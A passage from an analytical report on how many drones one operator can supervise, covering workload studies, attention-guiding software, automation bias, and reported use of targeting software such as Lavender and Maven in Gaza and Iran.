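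The workload score is harder to interpret. It combined five kinds of workload, and the team could measure some of them much better than others:

| Kind of workload | Where the estimate came from |
|---|---|
| Cognitive | Heart rate, its variability, and background noise |
| Physical | Heart rate, breathing and posture |
| Auditory | A noise meter that failed during every shift; random values around the average filled the gaps |
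| Speech | A microphone in six shifts; an average from a computer model in the other six |
| Visual | An average from a computer model in all 12 shifts |

The weakness in the last row is the most serious. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues took visual workload from an earlier model of one person supervising one large drone. The score therefore included the same visual workload whether the commander was watching ten vehicles or a hundred. Yet one commander rated looking as the largest part of the job, at 35 per cent of the total. If following a hundred icons takes more visual effort than following one aircraft, the true share of overload was higher than 3 per cent.

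Stress may have pushed the score the other way, because it raises heart rate and breathing, which the algorithm can misclassify as physical effort. The commanders' own ratings were lower than the algorithm's on average. The score has errors in both directions and comes from only two people, so 3 per cent is a rough figure for them. Both knew the system unusually well, so it is also a poor forecast for a newly trained soldier.

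### The morning with visitors

A third of all overload readings came from one two-hour shift on 16 November, when DARPA had invited guests to watch. The team wanted to launch all 91 of its real vehicles at once and keep as many as possible moving until the guests left at about 10:35. Shortly before the start, the commander rated their own stress at seven out of seven.

During those 35 minutes, 70 of 432 readings, or 16 per cent, were in the overload range. The share fell to just under 5 per cent for the rest of the shift. When many vehicles launch together, they block one another's paths, and a commander would normally wait for them to clear the jam themselves. With an audience outside, this commander stepped in early and issued extra orders to get the swarm moving. The score peaked at 10:07, when the commander was trying to tell which drones were still stuck and whether the ones flying home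 had finished their jobs or been knocked out.

Nerves may explain some of this. At the start of the shift, the algorithm put the commander's physical workload at 61, although the job involved little more than standing and moving two hand controllers. But the longest unbroken overload of the shift came after the guests had gone. It began at 10:43 and lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander tried to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries.

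For an armed swarm, when the commander is overloaded matters more than the average share of time spent overloaded. If a drone had requested approval for a strike at 10:43 and a proper check took two minutes, the commander would have been overloaded throughout the check. Such requests are likely to cluster at moments like this, because a swarm that has just run into an enemy loses vehicles and finds targets at the same time.

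### Four minutes of overload with almost nothing flying

The longest overload of the exercise came the next day, when hardly any vehicles were moving. Wind gusted to 28 miles per hour and the radio network kept failing. By 12:44, the team had launched only two drones, as a test. For the next four minutes and 15 seconds, the commander's score stayed above 60 as they tried to send orders through a system that was not responding. Half an hour later, the same commander was supervising more than 100 simulated vehicles, and the score stayed mostly in the normal range.

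Later in the shift, real drones began falling out of the sky soon after launch. The commander's display was not showing where they were, and colleagues were asking for them to be recalled. The contrast suggests that broken equipment can add more to an operator's workload than a large swarm that works, although simulated vehicles are easier to command than real ones because they never block one another.

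The commanders' own accounts fit this pattern. One felt "red lined" when they could not trust the automatic assignment of vehicles and had to pick each one by hand. On one occasion, this commander had to launch only simulated drones from a list that also contained real ones, and a wrong choice could have endangered the safety crew on the ground. At another point, when positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date, the commander said, "We were flying blind." Both commanders also said that talking to colleagues added to their workload because it pulled their attention out of the virtual town.

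A similar problem with selecting vehicles arose on 13 November, but the algorithm classified only about 2 per cent of that shift's readings as overload. Either the strain was brief or the algorithm missed some of it.

On the last day, the two commanders ran the swarm together, each taking part of the town, with 140 real vehicles in the launch area. The commander wearing sensors never reached overload and found the job easier than usual. The other, whose workload nobody measured, found it harder because they had to talk more and work out whose orders had caused what. Adding a second operator may therefore reduce the first one's workload by less than half.

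### What the tags left out

DARPA marked everything of interest in the town with printed codes similar to QR codes. One code might stand for a civilian, another for an enemy fighter or a bomb. When a drone read a code, software looked it up and put the matching icon on the commander's display, so nobody had to decide whether a man was carrying a rifle or a shovel. DARPA used the codes so that the teams could concentrate on making the swarm larger.

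Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system which had to recognise real objects would make more false identifications, and that sorting these out could add to the commander's workload. Live video would help, but in earlier exercises the programme had found it of little use outdoors because the images were poor, bandwidth was short and vehicles often lost contact. Inside buildings the vehicles had no link at all. A commander asked to approve a strike would have had an icon and almost nothing to check it against, much like the participants in Holbrook's experiments who had only their memory and usually deferred to the robot.

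Checking would also take time that the commanders did not have. If each of 100 vehicles suggested one target an hour and a proper check took two minutes, the commander would need 200 minutes of checking every hour. Even one suggestion per vehicle every four hours would take up 50 minutes of each hour, on top of running the swarm.

The analysis also measured the commanders' workload but did not count their errors, such as tags they overlooked or orders they should not have given. The trial is good evidence that an expert can launch and redirect a very large group of robots when the software works, but it provides very little evidence about whether that expert could judge the group's targets.

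### Six pilots and up to 96 delivery drones

A later civil study, *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), filled one of the gaps by measuring the visual workload of pilots who supervise drones for the delivery company Wing. Six pilots each did two one-hour sessions in a simulator covering part of the Dallas–Fort Worth area, wearing eye trackers and other sensors.

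In the first session, about 30 drones were in the air at a time. Half of the pilots had drones flying from 10 bases, which Wing calls nests, and the other half from 24. In the second session, every pilot had 24 nests and an average of about 76 drones, with a peak of 96. Each session included three unexpected events: one crewed aircraft coming close, then two at once, then a change in the weather.

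Average workload was 28.5 with 10 nests, 29.4 with 24 nests and 29.2 with the larger fleet, on the same scale from 0 to 100. It never came near the overload line of 60. The researchers had expected their computer model to predict too much work, and it did. The model started from this formula for the work of watching *n* drones:

workload = *a* × (1 + 0.5 × ln *n*)

Here *a* is the workload of watching one drone, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes people scan a crowded screen more efficiently than an empty one, so each extra drone adds less work than the one before. Ten drones are a little more than twice as much work as one, and going from 30 to 76 adds about 17 per cent. With the pilots' other tasks included, the model predicted average scores of 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one, both well into the overload range. The model was built with the same software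 tool as the one that supplied the visual part of the workload score in the OFFSET trial, which is another reason to treat that part with caution.

Adams and colleagues go too far when they write that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. All six pilots flew the larger fleet second, when they knew what to expect, so practice may have hidden some of the effect of the extra drones.

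The pilots' job also explains why fleet size mattered so little. The drones flew and delivered by themselves, and a pilot's main decision was whether to pause new departures. One pause applies to the whole fleet, so 76 drones require no more decisions than 30. Strikes, however, need approval for each target, so a fleet that finds twice as many targets needs twice as many approvals.

### The weather change that pilots missed

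The pilots correctly answered 93 to 96 per cent of the questions about the situation, but many of the questions were easy. In quiet periods, pilots could answer one of the three questions correctly by naming any crewed aircraft on the screen, and the correct answer to the other two was "no".

The change in the weather was a better test. Near the end of each session, the experimenters changed the on-screen weather report to one bad enough that the pilot should have paused deliveries. In the first session, four of the six pilots had not paused them when the experimenters questioned them about two minutes later. Three still had not when asked again, more than five minutes after the change. Adams and colleagues think these pilots probably had not noticed the new report.

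The new weather report was a few lines of coded text in a corner of the screen, unlike the weather tools the pilots normally used, and most pilots did better in the second session. But the pilots who missed it were not overloaded, and they had only about 30 drones. The MIT group had found the same weakness when idle operators left drones circling. A low workload score shows that an operator has attention to spare, but the operator may still be looking at the wrong part of the screen. In a strike, an operator might similarly miss a bus pulling up beside a target they had already checked.

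### Whether the number of aircraft drives workload

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to decide how many civil drones one person may fly in the United States, so it has paid for research on this question. In the FAA-funded review *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements*, Adams, Uriarte, Sanchez and colleagues (2022) examined about 100 papers for ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the agency. They found no field studies in which people flew several drones on missions like those companies are considering. Most studies used simulations, often with unrealistic aircraft, and relied heavily on participants' own ratings. Very few measured safety directly, for example by counting collisions or lost drones.

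The ASSURE team then built computer models of two jobs. In one, a supervisor watched up to 100 delivery drones, and in the other, a supervisor directed up to 11 drones that lit controlled fires along a ridge and watched them burn. The number of drones was a main driver of workload in both models, although most of the effects in the delivery model were small. The fire supervisor was often overloaded with only four drones, but the team thought this workload estimate was probably too high.

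These results are weaker than they look because the team built a link between drones and workload into the models, using a logarithmic formula like the one later used in the Wing study. When the Wing study measured real pilots, the link almost disappeared. Measurements deserve more weight than a model's assumptions, at least for drones that work independently and rarely need help. However, the three projects are not independent checks on one another, because Julie Adams, the Oregon State University researcher who led the development of the workload algorithm, is the first author of all three.

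The models are more useful for studying what happens when something goes wrong. Industry experts told the ASSURE team to expect about one unexpected event per drone per week. For a fleet of 100, that is about 14 a day, though the drones would handle most of them without help. In the model, a lost radio link or a collision added much less to the supervisor's workload if a specialist colleague took over the affected drone at once. General Atomics chose a similar arrangement for its Reapers, with a separate crew for any aircraft that received a strike mission. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* leaves the specialist's workload and the handover for later research.

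NASA's studies suggest that one person can supervise fewer aircraft when the work is more demanding. Researchers at its Langley centre showed operators static mock-ups of a control screen with ten aircraft. The operators worried about the amount of information, and the researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten "would fundamentally change the task", according to Aerospace America. They based this conclusion on the mock-ups, and in the project's real flights each person monitored only one drone. Michael Politowicz, a researcher on the project, warned that the number of drones one person can supervise depends on what the operator has to do, and may not carry over from one kind of drone to another.

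One person seems able to manage four small drones when the work is simple. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten pilots each supervise four drones mapping a simulated wildfire. The pilots rated their workload as low, even when bad weather affected all four drones at once. But each trial lasted only about 15 minutes, and the pilots responded to trouble by choosing from three ready-made plans, such as sending a drone back to base. Their ratings of how well they understood the situation ranged from 15 to 41 out of a possible 46, so an average would be a poor guide to what any one pilot could handle.

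### Messages as a source of workload

A NASA-sponsored working group on flying several aircraft per operator met in July 2025. Research presented there found that the need to communicate changed workload and performance more than the number of drones did, according to DRONELIFE's *NASA Working Group Targets Autonomous Multi-Aircraft UAS Operations* (2026). Samantha Emerson, who leads the project for the research company Aptima, says nearby air traffic and the size of the area also matter. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

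The finding is consistent with what the OFFSET commanders said about being interrupted, and with the experience of the Predator crew over Uruzgan, who had one aircraft but dozens of chat and radio exchanges. An air force could therefore overload an operator without adding any aircraft, by making the same person answer a ground unit, a commander and a team of video analysts. Cutting messages is also risky, because one of them may be a warning about children. It might be better to give routine messages to a colleague and leave the operator with those relevant to the strike.

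### Fatigue in drone inspection

None of these tests shows how well a supervisor performs after weeks of this work. In the OFFSET exercise, the team spent an average of 13.5 hours a day at the site, seven days a week, and the commanders' ratings of their own fatigue rose during the long shifts. One commander said that after three hours they probably couldn't have stood much longer, but thought sitting down would have solved the problem. In the ASSURE models, lost sleep had almost no effect on a delivery supervisor's workload, but a tired fire supervisor took longer over each task, which follows from how the fatigue software works.

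Snowil Lopes's 2025 dissertation at Clemson University dealt with fatigue more directly. It studied people working with inspection drones whose AI helps find defects in structures such as bridges. In one study, tired operators trusted the system less and had a higher workload. In another, trust fell and workload rose when the AI was less reliable. *Building Safer Drone Operations* (Ley and Carnaroli, 2026) reports that monotony and intense work produced substantial fatigue even in fairly short shifts. It credits a separate research review with nearly the same finding, so it is not clear how much of it comes from Lopes's experiments.

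Lower trust may not protect a tired operator from automation bias. In the Navy sonar experiment, tired participants kept accepting suggestions even as their trust fell. Checking takes effort, so a tired person may doubt a label without opening the second camera view.

Inspection also leaves time to correct mistakes, unlike a strike. An engineer can return to a bridge the next day to check a suspected crack. If a tired operator accepts the suggested label and the drone fires at a lorry, checking afterwards can only establish what the lorry was carrying.

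### One aircraft per pilot

In US civil aviation, section 107.35 of the federal regulations prohibits one person from operating several small drones at the same time without a waiver from the FAA, according to *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022). The ASSURE team thought the agency would have to fill large gaps in the research before it could lift the restriction.

An inspector can easily enforce a limit on the number of aircraft by counting them, but such a limit is crude because it does not account for how many decisions each aircraft requires. A limit on decisions would fit the evidence better, but a regulator would have to know how long each decision takes and what else the operator is doing. The FAA's civil rule does not bind the armed forces, so a military unit needs no waiver to have one person supervise ten armed drones.

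## Software that directs the operator's attention

Limiting the number of drones reduces the operator's work, but engineers have more often tried to help the operator choose what to look at next. In the MIT simulation, drones waited mostly because nobody had noticed that they needed help, so software that points the operator to the right drone at the right moment could in principle recover much of that waiting time.

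### How the order of tasks changes the waiting

Suppose three drones need the operator at the same moment. One needs a route change that takes 30 seconds, another has a fault that takes 60 seconds to resolve, and the third has a proposed target that takes 120 seconds to check. The work takes 210 seconds in any order, but the order determines how long each drone waits.

| Order | Route change waits | Fault waits | Target check waits | Average |
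|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest task first | 0 s | 30 s | 90 s | 40 s |
| Longest task first | 180 s | 120 s | 0 s | 100 s |
| Route change, target check, fault | 0 s | 150 s | 30 s | 60 s |

Taking the shortest task first gives the lowest average wait, but it leaves the target check until last. If short requests keep arriving, the operator may never get to it. If the suspected launcher will disappear into a wood within a minute, the third order is better, provided the fault can wait two and a half minutes. A scheduling aid therefore needs estimates of how long each task takes, how long it can wait and how much it matters.

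When one operator has more checks than they have time to do, software that reorders the checks can only determine which ones get skipped.

Ortiz and Langbort, in *On Multi-UAV Scheduling for Human Operator Target Identification*, tried to control when the tasks arrive as well. In their design, two drones each fly over a series of targets, and an operator with a single screen classifies each target as friend or foe. Software chooses which drone's video to show and adjusts both drones' speeds. For two targets that need viewing times *t*₁ and *t*₂, a schedule works if it meets two conditions:

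- Each target stays in view for at least its own viewing time.
- At least *t*₁ + *t*₂ passes between the moment the first target comes into view and the moment the second one leaves it.

The software looks for speeds that meet both conditions and finish the second target as early as possible. In all 100 simulated missions, it gave every target the required two seconds on screen. Under a simpler rule, one drone hurried to its target and then slowed down, while the other flew slowly throughout. That rule succeeded in 72 per cent of one set of missions and 76 per cent of another. In one failure, a target was on screen for only 0.65 seconds.

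No people took part, so the simulations cannot show whether two seconds is long enough to tell friend from foe. The guarantee also requires the targets on each drone's path to be far enough apart, about 148 metres in these simulations. The camera covered 45 metres of ground, which a drone at its slowest speed crossed in 2.25 seconds, so a two-minute check would need a drone that can circle or hover.

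### An adviser for six search drones

*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious aid that learns from the way people work. It helps an operator supervise six simulated drones searching a town for missing people. A neural network marks possible people in the drones' images, but it made many mistakes in early tests, so the operator has to approve each find, much as in a suggestion-only strike system.

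The network's confidence determines what happens next. If it exceeds a high threshold, the drone stops and waits for the operator. If it exceeds only a lower one, the drone takes a closer look and sends an alert that expires unless the confidence rises. The operator also handles malfunctions, reads intelligence messages and can change the drones' height, speed and thresholds. With six drones, these tasks compete for attention, and the software recommends which to do next. It works in four steps:

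1. It analyses recordings of people doing the job without advice. For each person, it calculates the average time they take over each kind of action and how often they judge real and false finds correctly.
2. It replays these sessions in the simulator with small changes, such as a different search height halfway through. This turned a small set of recordings into about 1,000 artificial sessions.
3. A machine-learning model uses the sessions to predict how well the rest of a mission will go from any given situation. The score it predicts can combine the number of people found with measures such as the ground covered and how long alerts wait.
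4. During a mission, the software lists the possible actions, estimates the situation that would follow each one, and shows the operator the three with the best predicted scores. In a tie, it puts possible finds first, starting with those the network is most confident about.

The operator is free to ignore the advice. Some decisions depend on information the software cannot use, such as an intelligence message about where a lost group was heading.

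Forty people took part in two batches. The first batch provided recordings for training the model, and each member of the second flew four 20-minute missions, two with advice and two without. Barr and colleagues do not give the size of the second batch, but ten of its members flew one particular mission without advice, so it probably had about 20 people.

With the software's advice, operators found 20 per cent more targets and searched 26.2 per cent more of the area. They rated their workload about the same (57.5 out of 100 with advice and 58.9 without). They changed the search settings 6.75 times on average, compared with 2.25 without advice, and 4.25 of those changes came directly from the software's recommendations. The advice therefore seems to have helped partly by prompting operators to make useful changes to the settings, which they usually neglected to do.

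The result for targets is less secure than the one for area. Its p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, which tests only for an improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Participants thought they could manage 7.5 drones with the aid and 6.8 without it, a difference of less than one drone.

The experiment did not test what happens when the advice is wrong. Its main measure was the number of people found, which suits a rescue because approving a false find only wastes a trip. If an aid for armed drones were trained to maximise the number of targets found, it could make operators faster at approving strikes without making them better at rejecting wrong ones.

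### Suggesting or dictating the next robot

Barr's software predicts the result of an action on the assumption that the operator's performance will stay the same. An earlier experiment found that the aid itself can change the operator's performance. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, returned to the maze in which people sent robots to fetch objects. Using data from 16 earlier participants, they calculated which kinds of robot an operator should help first in each minute of the mission. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost, and their model predicted that an eight-robot team following this order would score almost three points more.

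Twelve new participants then supervised eight robots in three ways. In manual mode they chose the next robot themselves, in guided mode the software highlighted the robots it recommended, and in automatic mode they pressed "Next" and the software chose. Scores did not differ significantly, and automatic mode had the lowest average. People spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each robot in automatic mode than in manual mode. Crandall and colleagues attribute the extra time to participants having to work out the situation of a robot they had not chosen.

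A computer upgrade also made the model's predictions wrong by making the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive. This minor change cut the average time for the visual search task from 20 seconds to 15, and the researchers had to correct the model before they could compare it with the results. A new camera or an unfamiliar enemy vehicle could just as easily make a drone aid's timings wrong.

Eight of the 12 participants liked guided mode best, and eight liked automatic mode least, although they found it less demanding. Crandall and colleagues conclude that software should guide the operator's attention rather than dictate it. That is sensible, but guidance did not measurably improve the score either. However, a study of 12 people could easily miss a modest benefit.

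An extra 1.6 seconds matters little when checking a target takes two minutes. But an operator sent to an unfamiliar drone may need to know more about earlier events, such as who has entered a house in the past hour, than an operator sent to a robot in a maze.

### When people correct the planner

People can also improve on the software's choices. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues gave one operator two unarmed drones, an armed drone and an uncrewed boat. The vehicles divided the tasks by auction, each bidding according to how much a task would improve its own plan. The operator approved or changed the overall plan, sent vehicles to search particular places, identified targets and authorised the use of weapons.

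The researchers compared people who worked with the planner in this way with an operator who accepted every plan and never added a search. The people changed about 30 per cent of the plans and found up to 50 per cent more targets. They also covered up to 30 per cent more ground when the software offered a new plan every 30 or 45 seconds, but not when it offered one every two minutes. Their guidance did not significantly improve the tracking of known targets or the destruction of hostile ones, but it did not worsen performance on any measured task.

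The 50 per cent figure covers only the nine of 31 participants who reviewed the plans when prompted, as they had been instructed to. These nine performed significantly better than the other 22, played more video games than average and had no military experience. Participants with military experience tended to have negative attitudes towards uncrewed vehicles. An air force therefore could not assume that its crews would behave like the nine. Cummings and colleagues also cite earlier work in which operators who refused to cooperate with the automation lowered the system's performance and increased their own workload.

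The people in this experiment helped most by deciding where and when to search. Nobody scored how accurately they identified targets, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well they would judge whether to approve a strike.

### Explanations, displays and vibrations

Directing an operator to a drone is only useful if they can quickly understand what it is doing. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed people 90-second recordings of search missions with several drones. In two of the recordings, one drone reported mist while another reported a person. Among online viewers, 64 per cent understood both events with short notes beside the drones on the map, compared with 48 per cent with detailed explanations.

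Only 78 online viewers took part across five recordings, or about 16 for each, so the gap amounts to two or three people. Their comments support the finding, since their most common complaint was that things happened too fast. Short notes, with details available on request, should therefore help when several drones need attention. An operator about to approve a strike still needs the details and enough time to read them.

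A better display may not solve the problem either. *FleetScape* uses a headset to show the operator miniature drones above a three-dimensional model of the buildings the fleet is inspecting. Six experienced pilots used it with fleets of different sizes, and the researchers paused the simulation to question them.

| Measure (average) | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
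| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The fall in the last row is partly a result of the task, because 15 drones covering 32.1 points each had already inspected about 90 per cent of the 532 points. The loss of awareness is more worrying because it appeared with only ten drones. With larger fleets, pilots tended to stop planning and respond to alerts instead. The study did not include a conventional display, so it cannot show whether the headset helped.

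An earlier version of FleetScape automatically centred, enlarged and followed whichever drone the pilot selected. Pilots reached the drone faster but complained that they lost track of the wider mission, so the designers made the change of view gentler. An armed drone's operator could have the same problem if the display zooms in on a target and pushes an approaching bus off the screen.

Vibration can alert an operator whose eyes are busy. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people a vest that vibrated to show the direction of other approaching vehicles. In the drone scenario, average self-rated awareness rose from 16.0 with screens alone to 21.5 with the vest. Workload did not change significantly.

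The rating was equally high when participants wore the vest with the screens switched off, so it is a doubtful measure of what they knew about the scene. The vest gave them the directions that the experimenters then asked them to report, so the task may simply have felt easier. Each participant also monitored only one vehicle at a time. A vibration could signal that the third drone needs attention, but the operator would still have to look at the video to judge the target.

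### Two operators with time to spare

Adding a person creates more time for checking, which no scheduling aid can do. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 48 people search for simulated explosives, 16 alone and 32 in pairs. Some had six robots that looked for bombs inside buildings, and others had those six plus eight that swept for mines outside. The two people in each pair shared the same robots and could talk through a chat window.

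Each member of a pair controlled over 35 per cent fewer robots than someone working alone. In the harder task, they also answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander and felt 27 per cent less time pressure. But pairs found less than twice as many targets as one person, averaging about seven bombs against five in the simpler task and about 30 mines against 28 in the harder one. Whetten and colleagues suggest that the tasks left little room for improvement, because there were only a few buildings to search and the remaining mines became harder to find.

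The commander's questions did not count towards the score, so the pairs' extra answers suggest that they had attention left over. An operator needs that spare attention to open another camera view or read a warning. An air force that measured only targets found would probably conclude that the second person was a waste of money.

Whetten and colleagues also ran a computer simulation in which two operators with five robots each outperformed one operator with ten, even after a 20 per cent deduction for the time spent coordinating. They assumed that more attention improves a robot's performance, up to a maximum, and left out human error. The simulation shows that the benefits of spare capacity could outweigh its drawbacks, but the best amount depends on the assumptions.

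Pairs in which one person handled most of the mine-sweeping robots tended to find more mines (a correlation of 0.89). This suggests one way to staff armed drones, with one person managing the aircraft and another checking targets. The second operator would still need evidence beyond the image the software provides.

### A second place for automation bias

An operator may accept a wrong label from the aid, and may also overlook whatever the aid does not point to. The students in Skitka's study overlooked events that their aid failed to announce.

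Barr's design shows how this could happen. The software can recommend raising the confidence thresholds, which reduces the number of alerts. In simulations based on eight recorded sessions, higher thresholds increased the number of targets found in five, so this can be good advice for a busy rescuer. But some doubtful objects then never reach a person. Among the remaining finds, the software breaks ties in favour of those with the highest confidence, although human judgement may be most useful on the doubtful ones.

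Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's results give this worry some support. When two drones reported events at once, most online viewers said they had looked at video from at least one, but only about 20 per cent had looked at both. The display also left out detailed explanations when a drone was confident. In one recording, a drone confidently reported mist that was not there, and only two of seven drone experts noticed the mistake. In another, a drone mistook an object for a person, and five of the seven experts believed it. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but every recording contained some explanation, so they could not compare the results with recordings that had none.

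Operators do not always follow software that directs their attention. In Crandall's guided mode, participants chose a recommended robot about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent when they could not see the recommendations. Barr's operators dealt with many alerts that were not on the advice list, partly because the list took a few seconds to update. But three-quarters of Crandall's participants did not think the recommendations were ideal or important, so operators might follow a better aid more closely, and then miss more when it was wrong.

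These experiments did not test the objection directly. A direct test would have the aid leave out a drone that urgently needed attention, then compare how many operators noticed it with and without the aid. For a strike system, the experimenters could put a child in a camera view that the aid never recommends.

Requiring the operator to approve each strike limits the danger, because a suggestion the operator never sees does not lead to a strike. But this requirement does not protect against software that shows the operator a target and leaves out the camera view with a child in it.

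## Software-generated target lists in Gaza and Iran

Armed forces already use software to propose targets. In the wars in Gaza and Iran, it reportedly drew up or sorted long lists of people and buildings, and humans approved the entries before an attack. This approval step is the same as with a drone that can only suggest targets, although the weapons included cruise missiles and these are not cases of one operator supervising several drones. In both wars, journalists have reported that the people responsible for approval had too little time or poor information.

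### Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy?

Much of what the public knows about the Israeli systems comes from one investigation in the Israeli magazine +972. In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) reported that the army had used an AI system to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. The authorised Spanish edition of the +972 Magazine (2024) article says its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers, whom Abraham identifies only by an initial. Fortune (2024) covered the story but could not verify their accounts. The claims about Lavender's error rate and how long officers spent on each target all depend on this anonymous testimony.

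The magazine's reports describe three systems with different tasks. Lavender marked suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, picked out buildings that militants might be using, reportedly "almost automatically". According to The Conversation, Where's Daddy? tracked people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they came home, often to their families.

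Even if Lavender correctly identifies a man as a member of Hamas's military wing, a strike on his house may also kill his children. The software's error rate counts only mistaken identities, so it excludes harm to anyone else in the house.

Early in the war, the officers said, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the software had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source quoted by Longreads (2024) said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. This figure is one person's memory of their own habit, not a measured average for the army. An officer called B., quoted by Common Dreams, described a check of "just a few seconds".

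Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, according to +972's reporting as summarised by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). If so, about 1,000 of every 10,000 people it marked were marked by mistake. Checking that the target was male would catch few of these mistakes. It would reveal that the software had marked a woman, but not that it had mistaken a male teacher for a fighter.

### The Israeli military's account

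The IDF, Israel's military, denies using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict who is one. In a statement to the Guardian, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said that analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives.

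Both accounts could be partly true. The military described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did. A database of suspects can also serve as a target list if officers start approving strikes from it. UPI (2024) made a similar point about a military spokesman's denial. Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of purported Hamas members is in effect a list of potential targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two sides, notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

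The accounts conflict over whether software predicted who was a militant, and outsiders cannot resolve that. The dispute over review times would be easier to settle, because the military's computers may have logged when officers opened and approved each file.

### What 20 seconds per target implies

At 20 seconds per target, one reviewer can make 180 decisions an hour. At ten minutes per target, the same reviewer can make six.

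| Time per target | Decisions per hour | Hours of work for 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 180 | 5.6 |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 33 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 167 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 1,000 |

With a 10 per cent error rate, the faster reviewer sees about 18 mistaken targets an hour. A list of 1,000 names would contain about 100 mistakes however slowly it was reviewed, and a reviewer who spent ten minutes confirming that each person was male would approve almost as many of them as one who spent 20 seconds. The extra time helps only if the reviewer uses it to check evidence that could show the label is wrong, such as the intercepted calls behind it or a second source on the person's job.

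Checking each target for ten minutes instead of 20 seconds would add about 161 hours of work for 1,000 targets. Twenty people could do that in one eight-hour day. If they caught half of the mistakes, they would spare 50 wrongly identified people and whoever was at home with them. Trained intelligence analysts may be scarce in a war, but this is little work for an army that can carry out 1,000 strikes.

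### How Maven proposes targets

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that reached the wars in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Google was an early technology partner but pulled out in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir stepped in. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, describes two main parts:

- **Computer vision.** Developers train software on images and video from drones and other sensors. It can then search new footage for vehicles, people and other objects.
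- **The Maven Smart System.** Palantir's program brings together data from drones, radar, satellites and text on one screen, where military staff can use it to choose targets and plan attacks.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that staff can plan a strike in Maven by clicking, dragging and dropping, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. A Bloomberg investigation found that staff fed candidate sites in Iran into Maven and that it recommended some of them for the first day of the war, according to Torpey (2026) in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, worked with Maven but did not directly create targets.

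Air Force Times reports that Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, suggested Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's figure was below 30 per cent. These figures are at least two years old, and image recognition has improved quickly, so they are a poor guide to the version used in Iran.

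A strike in Syria in October 2019 shows what can happen even when the software detects something real. While US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, most American surveillance was trained on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the men in the vehicle died, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

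Maven correctly detected the vehicle, so this would count as a success if we measured only detections. But the commander had to judge, in the middle of a raid, whether the people inside were a threat. Without Maven, the vehicle might have gone unnoticed. When a system finds more objects, people have more of these judgements to make.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

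A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer for each, because several teams can work at once and planners had been developing potential targets in Iran for years. Even if all the reviews took place that day, seven people working at any one time, each on a different target, could have spent ten minutes per target. Covering the day in eight-hour shifts would have taken 21 people.

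So the number of strikes alone did not force anyone to rush, but the planners may still have had too much to review. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which relays Washington Post reporting, describes hundreds of locations added to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack and large amounts of intelligence on each target, some of it several years old. Ten minutes is enough to look at a few images and check them against a map, but not to read a long file. Officials also told Bloomberg that the pace of the opening assault left less time for further confirmation.

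### The strike on the school in Minab

One of the places hit on the first day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ:

- O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children.
- A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.
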